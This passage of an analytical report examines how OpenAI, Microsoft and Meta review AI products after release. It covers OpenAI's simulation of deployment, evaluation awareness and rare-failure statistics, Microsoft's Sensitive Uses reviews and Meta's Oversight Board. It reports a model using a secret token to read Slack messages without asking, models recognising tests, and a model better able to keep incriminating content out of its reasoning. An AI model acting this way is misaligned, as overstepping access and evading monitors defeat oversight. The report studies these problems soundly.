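To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own real conversations. The model and the users' requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The simulation turned out to cause most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

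### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. The researchers measured it by showing GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking it whether each came from a test or from real use.

GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations, often ones in which people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that it also gave this label to 5.1% of simulated conversations, so by this measure the simulation looked like real use.

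A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone will grade or monitor it. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of conversations from conventional alignment tests. Again, the simulated conversations were close to the real ones. This was a favourable case, though, because GPT-5.2 was answering requests that people had originally sent to the same model.

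A coding agent is harder to simulate. It may use hundreds of tools in one task, reading files, running programs and sending messages. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the researchers want to predict, so they have a second AI model simulate the tools' results. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated version side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model the original task record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

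OpenAI later used this version on GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user had asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking.

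But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could suspect a test without writing that down. The same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

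### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose researchers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no case of some failure. That does not make the true rate zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that a single conversation is free of the failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 10,000 are free of it is (1 − *p*)^10,000. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

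(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

**The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3 in 10,000 even if a sample of 10,000 conversations contains no cases.** Dividing 3 by the sample size gives this upper limit for any large random sample with no cases. If each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in early 2025 had one conversation a week, that rate would mean up to 150,000 failures every week.

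The GPT-6 Astra system card reports no case of the most severe kind of misbehaviour, in which a harmful act is part of a broader plan, among the 54,218 tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate for tasks like these could still be as high as 3 ÷ 54,218, or about 1 in 18,000. It could be higher still if the monitor missed any cases.

Detecting rarer failures takes much larger samples. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They also say researchers will still need tests aimed at rare and severe harm.

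### What the method misses

Deployment Simulation itself relies on the design assumption that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. But when a model gains an ability, people bring it requests that no earlier conversation contains. The researchers also leave out some conversations, so the forecast doesn't cover someone who uploads a medical report or talks to the model through another company's app.

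The method also stops after one reply, so the researchers cannot observe how that reply affects the reader. A grader can flag a sentence that encourages dependence, but cannot determine whether someone sees less of their friends after six months of such conversations. OpenAI separately tests long conversations with a simulated user, but because that user is software, these tests cannot show the effects on a person either.

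Errors in the grader are harder to notice, because the researchers use the same one before and after release. If it misses half of all harmful replies each time, the forecast will look accurate even though those replies go uncounted. Graders can also flag harmless replies. *GPT 5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, notes that OpenAI suspected such false alarms when GPT-5.5 appeared to get worse in some categories, and planned to investigate. The commentary argues that a developer without time to investigate should assume the worst until it has, which seems right for a test meant to inform a release.

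The 20 categories don't include sycophancy, the fault behind the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The automated audit is supposed to fill such gaps, and it found no new type of misbehaviour in real GPT-5.4 conversations. The researchers concluded that no new type was more common than about 3 in 100,000, but this assumes that the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is one discovery, calculator hacking, which was fairly common. The audit also covers only misaligned behaviour by the model, so it could miss a product that works as designed but serves people badly.

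### Public conversations as a substitute

People outside OpenAI can't sample its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection, instead. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who let its creators publish the transcripts in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

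The WildChat results were informative even though the conversations were two to three years old, about two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in real use. When Williams and colleagues compared data sources across three models, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

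WildChat can give outside evaluators a rough idea of which failures are common and which are rare. It is much less useful for judging small differences between models or for evaluating agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than in the rest.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0 times. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts.

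Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking barely changed when they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

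An outside group could run the same test on any model it can access, including before release if the developer gave it early access. But it could not check whether its forecast was right, because only the developer has the production data. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check public collections against their private data and to help build newer collections that include agents' work. Until other companies make that check, outsiders cannot know whether WildChat, which consists entirely of old ChatGPT conversations, predicts the behaviour of those companies' models as well as it predicts the behaviour of OpenAI's.

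## Microsoft's internal review office and annual report

Microsoft has published much more than OpenAI about who reviews its AI products and what rules they follow. Its Office of Responsible AI is a standing review group, and its Responsible AI Standard sets internal rules for its AI systems. The office runs the Sensitive Uses review, an extra check on systems that could seriously affect people's lives. Since 2024, Microsoft has described this work in an annual transparency report.

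Product teams do most of the work themselves. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, colleagues called Responsible AI champions help them apply the Standard, and a corporate vice-president is accountable for each group. The vice-presidents sit on a council that meets quarterly under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The Office of Responsible AI leads policy writing, advises the teams and oversees difficult cases.

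### What triggers a review

The second version of the Standard, which Microsoft (2022) made public, requires every team to complete an Impact Assessment and get it approved before development starts. In Microsoft's template, the team writes down the product's design assumptions. It explains how the system will solve the problem behind each intended use, then lists the system's stakeholders and the benefits and harms each might experience.

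The team must also report the system to the Office of Responsible AI if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria, which appear with examples in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026):

- It could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in an industrial workplace.
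- It could restrict people's human rights, as with computer vision in public spaces that might limit freedom of assembly.

A report on any of these grounds starts a Sensitive Uses review. A separate list of Restricted Uses covers applications that Microsoft limits or rules out in advance.

This trigger is weak because it depends on what the team can foresee. A team that wrongly believes nobody will ask its chatbot for medical advice may see no reason to report the chatbot. For generative AI, employees now answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign the relevant requirements. These questions leave less room for wishful thinking than asking people to rate their own product's risk, but the answers still describe the product as its makers imagine it.

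### What the reviewers can require

The Sensitive Uses team includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and specialists in cybersecurity and public policy. A wider panel adds expertise in fields such as human rights and privacy. Together they can set requirements that go beyond the Standard.

One such case was Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiology report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could be filed. According to Microsoft, by the end of the public preview radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. These acceptance rates have the same weakness as OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, since a busy radiologist may accept a draft because it is right or because checking it takes time. The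 team also measured specific errors, such as findings that appeared in the draft but not in the radiologist's report, but Microsoft did not include those error rates, which would be better evidence.

Reviewers have sometimes refused to support a use. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page that describes an earlier version of the process, gives the example of a law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around. The reviewers would not support its use at traffic stops because they thought the technology was too immature to contain the harm from its mistakes, and the agency dropped the idea. They allowed a trial of the two prison uses on condition that people kept control, staff received training, and the agency came back to Microsoft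 before going further.

It is less clear whether the reviewers can stop a launch on their own. Microsoft wrote on the training page that it had "advised" some teams not to proceed, and that senior leaders made the final decisions on novel, high-impact cases. The 2022 Standard gives the office more explicit power in one case, letting it decide what happens next when a system fails the additional tests that some Sensitive Uses require. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

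### How a released product comes back

The 2022 Standard contains several routes by which a product can return for review after release.

| Event | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| A year passes, the product gains a new intended use, or it moves to a new release stage | Update the Impact Assessment and review it again |
| A year passes | Check again whether the product counts as a Sensitive or Restricted Use |
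| A measure no longer meets its target | Agree a plan with the original reviewers and, for Sensitive Uses, with the Office of Responsible AI |
| The team identifies a new use | Decide whether to support it, or tell customers that the product does not support it |
| Evidence refutes the belief that the product is fit for an intended use | Stop presenting the product as suitable for that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the product |

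The rule in the last row comes closest to a reflexive review, but its mildest option lets Microsoft change its customer materials, warn existing customers and leave the product running. Teams must also record in advance how long it would take to roll back the whole system.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard and did not say in its 2026 report whether the yearly reviews remain. It has published only scattered examples of products that returned for any kind of review. One review followed an outside academic study, which found in March 2020 that speech recognition across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for members of some Black and African American communities as for white users. Microsoft (2022) concluded that its own pre-release tests had not covered enough of the variety in people's speech. It consulted a sociolinguist, set out to collect more data, and based part of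 the new Standard on this experience. But it gave no later error rates, so readers can't tell whether the gap narrowed.

Customers prompted a smaller change to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in the company's office software. Microsoft had assumed that a single privacy setting could control both web search and a group of other features. Many customers wanted to switch off only web search, so Microsoft gave them a separate control in November 2024. Microsoft carried out a much broader check to prepare for the European Union's first bans on certain AI practices, which took effect in February 2025. It surveyed its engineering teams about systems already on the market, and experts followed up on unclear answers. Microsoft did not report how many systems it had to change.

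### The retirement of emotion inference in Azure Face

Azure Face is a cloud service that other companies' software can use to analyse faces. When Microsoft published the new Standard in June 2022, it announced that it was retiring the Azure Face features that inferred people's emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup.

Microsoft abandoned the assumption that faces reveal emotions reliably enough to sell emotion recognition for general use. A smiling person may be happy, embarrassed or just polite. Microsoft gave three reasons for the change: scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are; inferences that work in one setting may fail in other uses, regions or demographic groups; and reading people's feelings from their faces raises serious privacy concerns.

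The lack of an agreed definition is the most fundamental of these problems. Microsoft could improve speech recognition by collecting more recordings because people broadly agree on what a correct transcript is. More photographs alone could not fix emotion inference, because nobody could say with confidence which label was correct. Withdrawing the feature was double-loop learning because Microsoft gave up the goal itself rather than trying to reach it more accurately. The same argument is much weaker for beards and makeup, which are visible, and Microsoft did not separately explain why it retired those features.

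Microsoft did not attribute the decision to an incident or name the person who made it. Experts inside and outside the company had raised the objections, and public audits had already drawn attention to errors in facial analysis. Microsoft made the change while bringing Azure Face into line with the new Standard, which requires teams to document how well a model's output represents the intended concept, and this is very hard to do for emotion inference.

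Microsoft said it would no longer provide "open-ended API access" to emotion inference, so customers could not build it into whatever software they liked. This wording leaves room for controlled uses, including in Microsoft's own products. The company also promised to review all its systems that are supposed to infer emotions, whether from faces or anything else, but did not promise to withdraw them. It kept facial recognition, which identifies people, but planned to restrict it to approved customers and uses after a transition period for existing customers.

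Those restrictions were still in force in 2025, with strict criteria for government agencies, and Microsoft's *Principles and approach* still includes Azure Face in its product list. Microsoft did not disclose in its announcement how many customers had used emotion inference. Some may have moved to a competitor, in which case the retirement protected fewer people than it seems to have.

A related problem has since appeared in general-purpose models, which can make inferences about people even when no one offers this as a feature. When Microsoft tested a Phi-4 model that accepts speech, the model inferred sensitive attributes from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, most often their personality or where they came from. A system message telling the model not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4%, but the model is available as open source, so a developer who runs a copy can leave the message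 out.

### Outside reports and the Copilot audit log

Anyone who finds a possible flaw in a Microsoft product can report it to the Microsoft Security Response Center. The centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft also wrote playbooks on 13 topics that tell security, product and legal staff how to respond to an AI incident, and staff practise using them.

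Of the full cases, 21.3% involved the disclosure of information and 13% involved what Microsoft calls "AI-derived harm". In about 40%, Microsoft either found no vulnerability or safety harm or could not reproduce the problem. Microsoft warns that the underlying data are noisy and that the percentages show only general patterns.

One investigation began when outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to access files without leaving a record in the Unified Audit Log. Administrators use this log to see what people do across Microsoft 365, so a gap could hide the theft of a confidential document. The failed assumption was that the log would capture access through Copilot just as it captures ordinary access.

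A separate logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs to learn the extent of the problem and which customers it might have affected. It found no evidence of customer harm or confirmed exploitation, and it fixed the gap. A search on this scale is much better evidence than an assurance, but customers could not repeat it with the audit log, which was missing the entries.

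In its account, Microsoft does not name the researchers or say how long the gap lasted, how many customers it might have affected, or whether it told those customers. It also does not describe any later test of the repaired log. When Microsoft confirms an issue in one AI service, its practice is to open companion cases for other services that use similar models, but it does not say whether it did so here or whether any other product had the same gap.

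Security reports are much more likely to reveal attacks than products that serve ordinary users badly. According to Microsoft, every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use, and none resulted from a malfunction or ordinary use. The products may have worked well for ordinary users, or the reporting process may have missed their problems. Security researchers are a major source of reports, and staff judge them against a list of security flaws and harmful content, so an overly agreeable chatbot, like GPT-4o in April 2025, might never have counted as an incident.

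Microsoft learned more about ordinary use by studying 37.5 million Copilot conversations, after removing identifying details. Health was the leading topic on phones, and nearly one in five health conversations concerned someone's own symptoms. Microsoft built Copilot Health, a separate space for health questions, in response to this demand. The product went through Sensitive Uses review before its release to selected US adults in May 2026.

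The product team worried that people leave out important facts. Someone who reports calf pain may not think to mention a recent long flight, so Copilot Health asks follow-up questions. This is a good example of evidence from use shaping a design. However, people were already asking ordinary Copilot about their symptoms, and Microsoft does not say whether it added the same questions there.

### The new Standard and other companies' AI

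More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Standard, and Microsoft analysed more than 100 existing and proposed laws in the process. The new version has core requirements for all models, platforms and applications, and additional requirements for particular situations. When AI agents gain new abilities, for example, Microsoft can update the rules for agents without rewriting the rest of the Standard.

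The Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of additional requirements, applies to open-ended conversations with systems that remember and adapt to their users. Teams must use techniques to keep the AI from behaving too much like a person and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

For the first time, the Standard also has a chapter for cases in which Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, either for its own staff or for the public through its websites and products. Before deployment, a team must:

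- check whether the planned use is Sensitive or Restricted
- study what the developer says about the application's limits
- assess the risks of using it in this particular setting
- record any remaining risk and the reason for going ahead.

After launch, the team monitors the application and, where appropriate, passes what it learns back to the developer. Without this feedback, the developer may not see how people use the product, and the company using it often can't change it itself. The chapter covers complete applications. If Microsoft builds its own product on another company's model, the developer rules apply instead.

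It is too early to tell how well this works. All four deployment examples in Microsoft's 2026 report involve its own products, so none of them tests the hardest part of the new chapter, which is getting information and changes from another company. One example is a web agent that answers customers' questions about Microsoft products. Fewer chats now need human support, which Microsoft counts as a benefit, but some customers may have given up, as with the electricity supplier's chatbot. Customers can still ask for a person, and engineers track their feedback, which should help show whether this is happening.

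### What the annual figures can show

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 generative AI cases. More than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. The Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019.

**Microsoft does not report how many of these reviews changed, delayed or stopped a product, or how many cases it reopened after launch.** The totals indicate how much reviewing takes place but not what it achieves. The 2,500 cases could have involved hard discussions or just quickly completed forms. Microsoft also describes the figures as "reviews" in some places and as submissions in others, so they may include cases that reviewers had not finished.

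Individual examples show that reviews do change products. While testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator, the team found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the user hadn't mentioned them. To reduce the risk of worrying images of children, the team made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. But Microsoft chose the examples, and every product in the main case studies of its 2025 and 2026 reports reached at least a limited release. The case studies don't show what happened when reviewers and a product team could not agree.

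A low number of blocked launches could be a sign of success, because reviewers who join a project early may solve the problem before there is any launch to block. That is a reasonable defence of leaving the number out, but it is a better reason to publish the number with an explanation. Microsoft could also report how often reviewers added requirements or how often teams withdrew a proposal.

A comparison with the 2025 report helps only a little.

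| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive Use cases | 77% involved generative AI, but no total | More than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 |
| Reviews that changed, delayed or stopped a product | No figure | No figure |
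| Cases reopened after launch | No figure | No figure |

The number of generative AI cases nearly doubled, but nobody can calculate a trend for Sensitive Use cases from these two reports because Microsoft changed how it sorts cases by risk and the first half of 2025 falls between the two reporting periods. The red team figures are the easiest to compare because both cover a calendar year, but they mostly concern testing before release.

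The 2026 report has a similar balance, with eight pages on release decisions and two on what happens afterwards, even though Microsoft describes its approach as a shift towards "continuous governance". Microsoft may do much more monitoring than it describes, but readers have little basis for judging how well that monitoring works.

Outside auditors have certified Microsoft products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Health, under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification is useful evidence that Microsoft has a working management process, but it doesn't show customers how often that process leads Microsoft to change its mind about a product.

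### Microsoft's case for publishing

Microsoft argues that people will adopt AI widely only if they are confident that it works reliably and securely. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that organisations increasingly need to demonstrate that they follow responsible practices, and that the industry needs shared ways to measure progress. The transparency report describes sharing information as a way to reassure regulators, customers and users and to support more targeted rules, and it invites readers to challenge the company's assumptions.

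Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it provides AI products and the tools to govern them. Its 2025 report cites a survey in which over 30% of respondents called the lack of governance and risk management solutions the top barrier to adopting and scaling AI. Even so, a hospital or bank choosing an AI system benefits from knowing who reviewed it and what its limits are, and publication gives outsiders specific claims to question. But this commercial interest also gives Microsoft more reason to publish examples of successful reviews than of failed ones. It could publish the number of launches that reviewers stopped and the number of cases they reopened without naming any product or customer.

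## Meta's outside Oversight Board and automated internal reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has two standing ways to review its own decisions. The Oversight Board, a group of academics, media veterans and civil-society figures from outside the company, examines disputed posts and publishes its reasoning. Internal product risk reviewers check new features for dangers such as privacy violations and harm to children, and their decisions aren't public. Since 2025, Meta has been automating much of the internal reviewers' work.

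### What the Board can order

Meta announced the Board in 2018, after scandals had badly damaged public trust in the company, and the Board began work in 2020 (Dawn, *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*). Most cases concern a post that Meta removed or left up. Users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process (the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world*, 2024), and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear and judges each against Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments.

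Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post, such as an order to take down a fake video, unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and how it enforces them, but Meta is free to refuse. It has promised only to consider each recommendation and answer it publicly within 60 days.

Meta can also change its rules first and hear from the Board later. In January 2025 it announced it was replacing its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, which users write. The Board then recommended that Meta keep comparing the notes with professional fact-checking on speed, accuracy and volume. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), a public table of its replies, still listed that reply in August 2026.

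Meta funds the Board through a trust. In 2024, it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added an undisclosed sum to fund the Board through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Money already in the trust is harder to withhold after an unwelcome ruling, but the Board still depends on Meta to renew its funding.

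### The Biden video and the move to labels

In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Biden with his adult granddaughter. In the original footage, he placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had indicated, and kissed her on the cheek. The clip looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. Another user reported the post, and Meta closed the report automatically without reviewing it. After an appeal, a human reviewer left the post up, and the user who had reported it took the case to the Board.

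Meta wrote its manipulated-media policy in 2020, when realistic AI-made content was rare and people worried mainly about video. The policy banned only videos made or altered with AI to show people saying words they never said. The Biden clip used ordinary editing to show him doing something he had not done, so in February 2024 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave it up. But the Board called the policy "incoherent" and said it focused too much on how a fake is made and not enough on the harm it does.

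This was a reflexive review in the full sense, because the Board found that Meta had applied its rule correctly and that the rule was wrong. It made three recommendations:

- cover audio as well as video, actions as well as speech, and fakes made by any method
- define the harms the policy is meant to prevent, such as interference with voting
- stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and label it instead, including every identical copy.

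Meta accepted all three in April 2024. In its reply, *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), it said it would start labelling AI-made content in May and, in July, stop removing videos solely because they were manipulated. It agreed with the Board that removing such content risked restricting free speech unnecessarily.

Meta might well have introduced labels without the Board's decision. It had begun reviewing the policy in spring 2023, before the Board took the case, and had consulted more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries. It had also surveyed over 23,000 people in 13 countries, of whom 82% favoured warning labels on AI-made content that shows people saying things they did not say. The Board's decision probably did influence how far Meta went and how publicly it had to explain itself.

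### Why so many fakes have no label

Meta now uses three labels. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) explains how each works.

| Label | What it covers | How a post gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Content made or altered with AI | Software detects industry-standard markers in a still image, or the user discloses the use of AI |
| High Risk | Digitally altered content that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter | Meta's in-house policy staff apply it after review |
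| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that someone used AI | Meta's in-house policy staff apply it after review |

Automatic labelling works only for still images, and it depends on hidden data that many AI tools attach to their output and users can easily remove. For video and audio, Meta relies on the person posting to disclose that the content is AI-made. In 2024 Meta assumed that it would learn of AI-made content from the tools or from users. That assumption holds best for honest users, so content meant to deceive is the least likely to be labelled, though it needs a label most. An unlabelled fake may even look more believable once people are used to seeing labels elsewhere.

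The Board's case from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran shows the result. On 15 June, two days into the war, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from Haifa, Israel. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Software also sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never got to it because Meta flags more posts than they can check.

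Meta's policy staff looked at the video only after the Board selected the case, and then decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. In March 2026 the Board ruled that they should have applied the High Risk AI label. This binding ruling achieved less than the Board's earlier questions, which had prompted Meta to investigate the page. Meta had disabled three accounts for violations such as misrepresenting identity, which removed the page and everything on it, so there was no post left to label when the Board ruled.

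The Board also searched Meta's platforms itself and found several versions of the video still circulating weeks later, none with a label. It had asked Meta in 2024 to label every identical copy, and Meta had promised to implement that recommendation in full. The Board cited a study which found that even images and videos from Meta's own AI tools received proper labels only some of the time.

A label also does little to limit a fake's spread. Users who try to share the post may see a warning, but the label doesn't cause Meta to show it to fewer people. Meta can do that when fact-checkers rate a post false. Some Board members therefore thought that labeling a fake without reducing its reach was not enough in a war.

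In two more cases, decided in September 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The councillor had reported the video of her, which falsely showed her excusing rape by refugees. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), nobody at Meta reviewed her report or her appeal. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and did not merit even an AI label.

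A majority of the Board found that the video was hate speech and would otherwise have needed a High Risk AI label. One minority thought that label was too restrictive. Another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice. Bell (2026) explained in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the Board asked Meta to prioritize reports about AI content.

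The Board picks individual cases that raise difficult questions, so they can't show what share of AI-made posts Meta labels correctly. The gap in automatic labelling is stronger evidence because it affects all video and audio.

### Who counts the recommendations

Meta and the Board each publish a success rate, but the two rates measure different things. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% (about 260) of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure includes recommendations Meta has agreed to explore but has not yet accepted.

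The Board's figure is older and somewhat stricter. *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives "implementation or progress" on 74% of more than 300 recommendations since January 2021. The Board's data team does the counting and requires Meta to prove that it has made a change. The Oversight Board also keeps a table that separates, for example, recommendations whose implementation published information demonstrates from those Meta declined after a feasibility assessment. Yet the 74% still combines finished work with work in progress. **Neither headline figure gives the number of recommendations that Meta has been shown to have carried out.**

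Meta's table of replies gives a more recent picture. It lists 24 recommendations that Meta answered between January and early August 2026:

| Meta's answer | Number |
|---|---:|
| Implementing fully | 4 |
| Implementing in part | 11 |
| Assessing feasibility | 3 |
| Work Meta already does | 4 |
| No further action | 2 |

The success rate is 75% if the top three rows count as success, as they do in Meta's headline figure. But Meta had agreed to only four recommendations in full and had finished one of those. Some of the rest were only months old, so the number should grow.

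Meta also marks a recommendation "complete" once it has done what it said it would do in its reply, even if that is only part of what the Board asked. For instance, the Board recommended in March 2026 that Meta invest in better tools for detecting AI content, and Meta marks that recommendation as both implemented in part and complete.

That was one of seven recommendations in the Israel–Iran case, and Meta agreed to none of them in full. It refused to create separate rules for AI-generated content, and was still assessing whether it could apply High Risk labels much more often. The Board had also asked it to look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners to flag it, and Meta replied that it already did. That is hard to reconcile with the case, in which Meta did not analyse the risk of imminent physical harm from the video and concluded there was none because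 no partner had flagged it.

Meta gave the same answer in February 2026 when the Board asked it to explain its different labels to users. A month later, the Board wrote that the only detailed public description of the labels was in its own decisions.

The 2024 recommendation on labels shows why the Board asks for proof. The Board said in advance that it would consider the recommendation implemented once Meta launched the labels and provided data on how often it had applied them in the first 90 days. Meta marks the recommendation complete in its table but doesn't give that figure there. Meta may have given it to the Board privately, but in September 2026 a majority of the Board was still asking for more openness about when Meta applies AI labels.

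Other recommendations have had a measurable effect. On the Board's advice, Meta improved the notices it sends to users when it removes their posts after a government report. Notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). These are Meta's own figures, but they measure what users receive, which is better evidence than a change in a policy's wording.

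### The automation of product risk reviews

The Board sees problems only after a feature is in use and someone has complained about a post, but Meta's internal reviewers can act earlier. Under the old system, a product team couldn't release an update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. Current and former employees say Meta has had to review products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

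Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments, according to internal documents reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet. Before launch, the team would confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default, and the product team would decide whether to request a review.

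Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", was auditing those decisions, and would keep human expertise for "novel and complex issues". However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

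Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later objected that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". In *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he said people write rules ahead of time and software applies them. For example, a new product might have to pass fixed rules on deleting data before a final human review. If the software flagged a problem, or the rules did not cover an issue, the case would go to a person.

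Sherman's account and the leaked documents may both be accurate, since AI could match a team's answers to rules that people wrote. They differ more seriously on who sends a project to a human reviewer. In the documents, it is mostly the product team, while Sherman says the software does too. But the software can assess a product only from the information it receives, much of which comes from the team's answers. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review has a similar weakness.

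In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process had produced more accurate and reliable compliance, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). He may be right, but a process that accurately checks products against existing requirements can still miss risks that no requirement covers.

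As of late 2026, the public record doesn't show what share of reviews Meta has automated, how many projects its software sends to human reviewers, or what the audits have found. It also doesn't show whether any launch went wrong because it lacked human review.

This figure is easy to confuse with the one in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which concerns the people who review users' posts, not the risk reviewers who assess Meta's own products. Hutchinson reported that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review and that Meta planned a further large increase. Success or failure in one kind of review is only weak evidence about the other.

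### Speed and consistency against judgement

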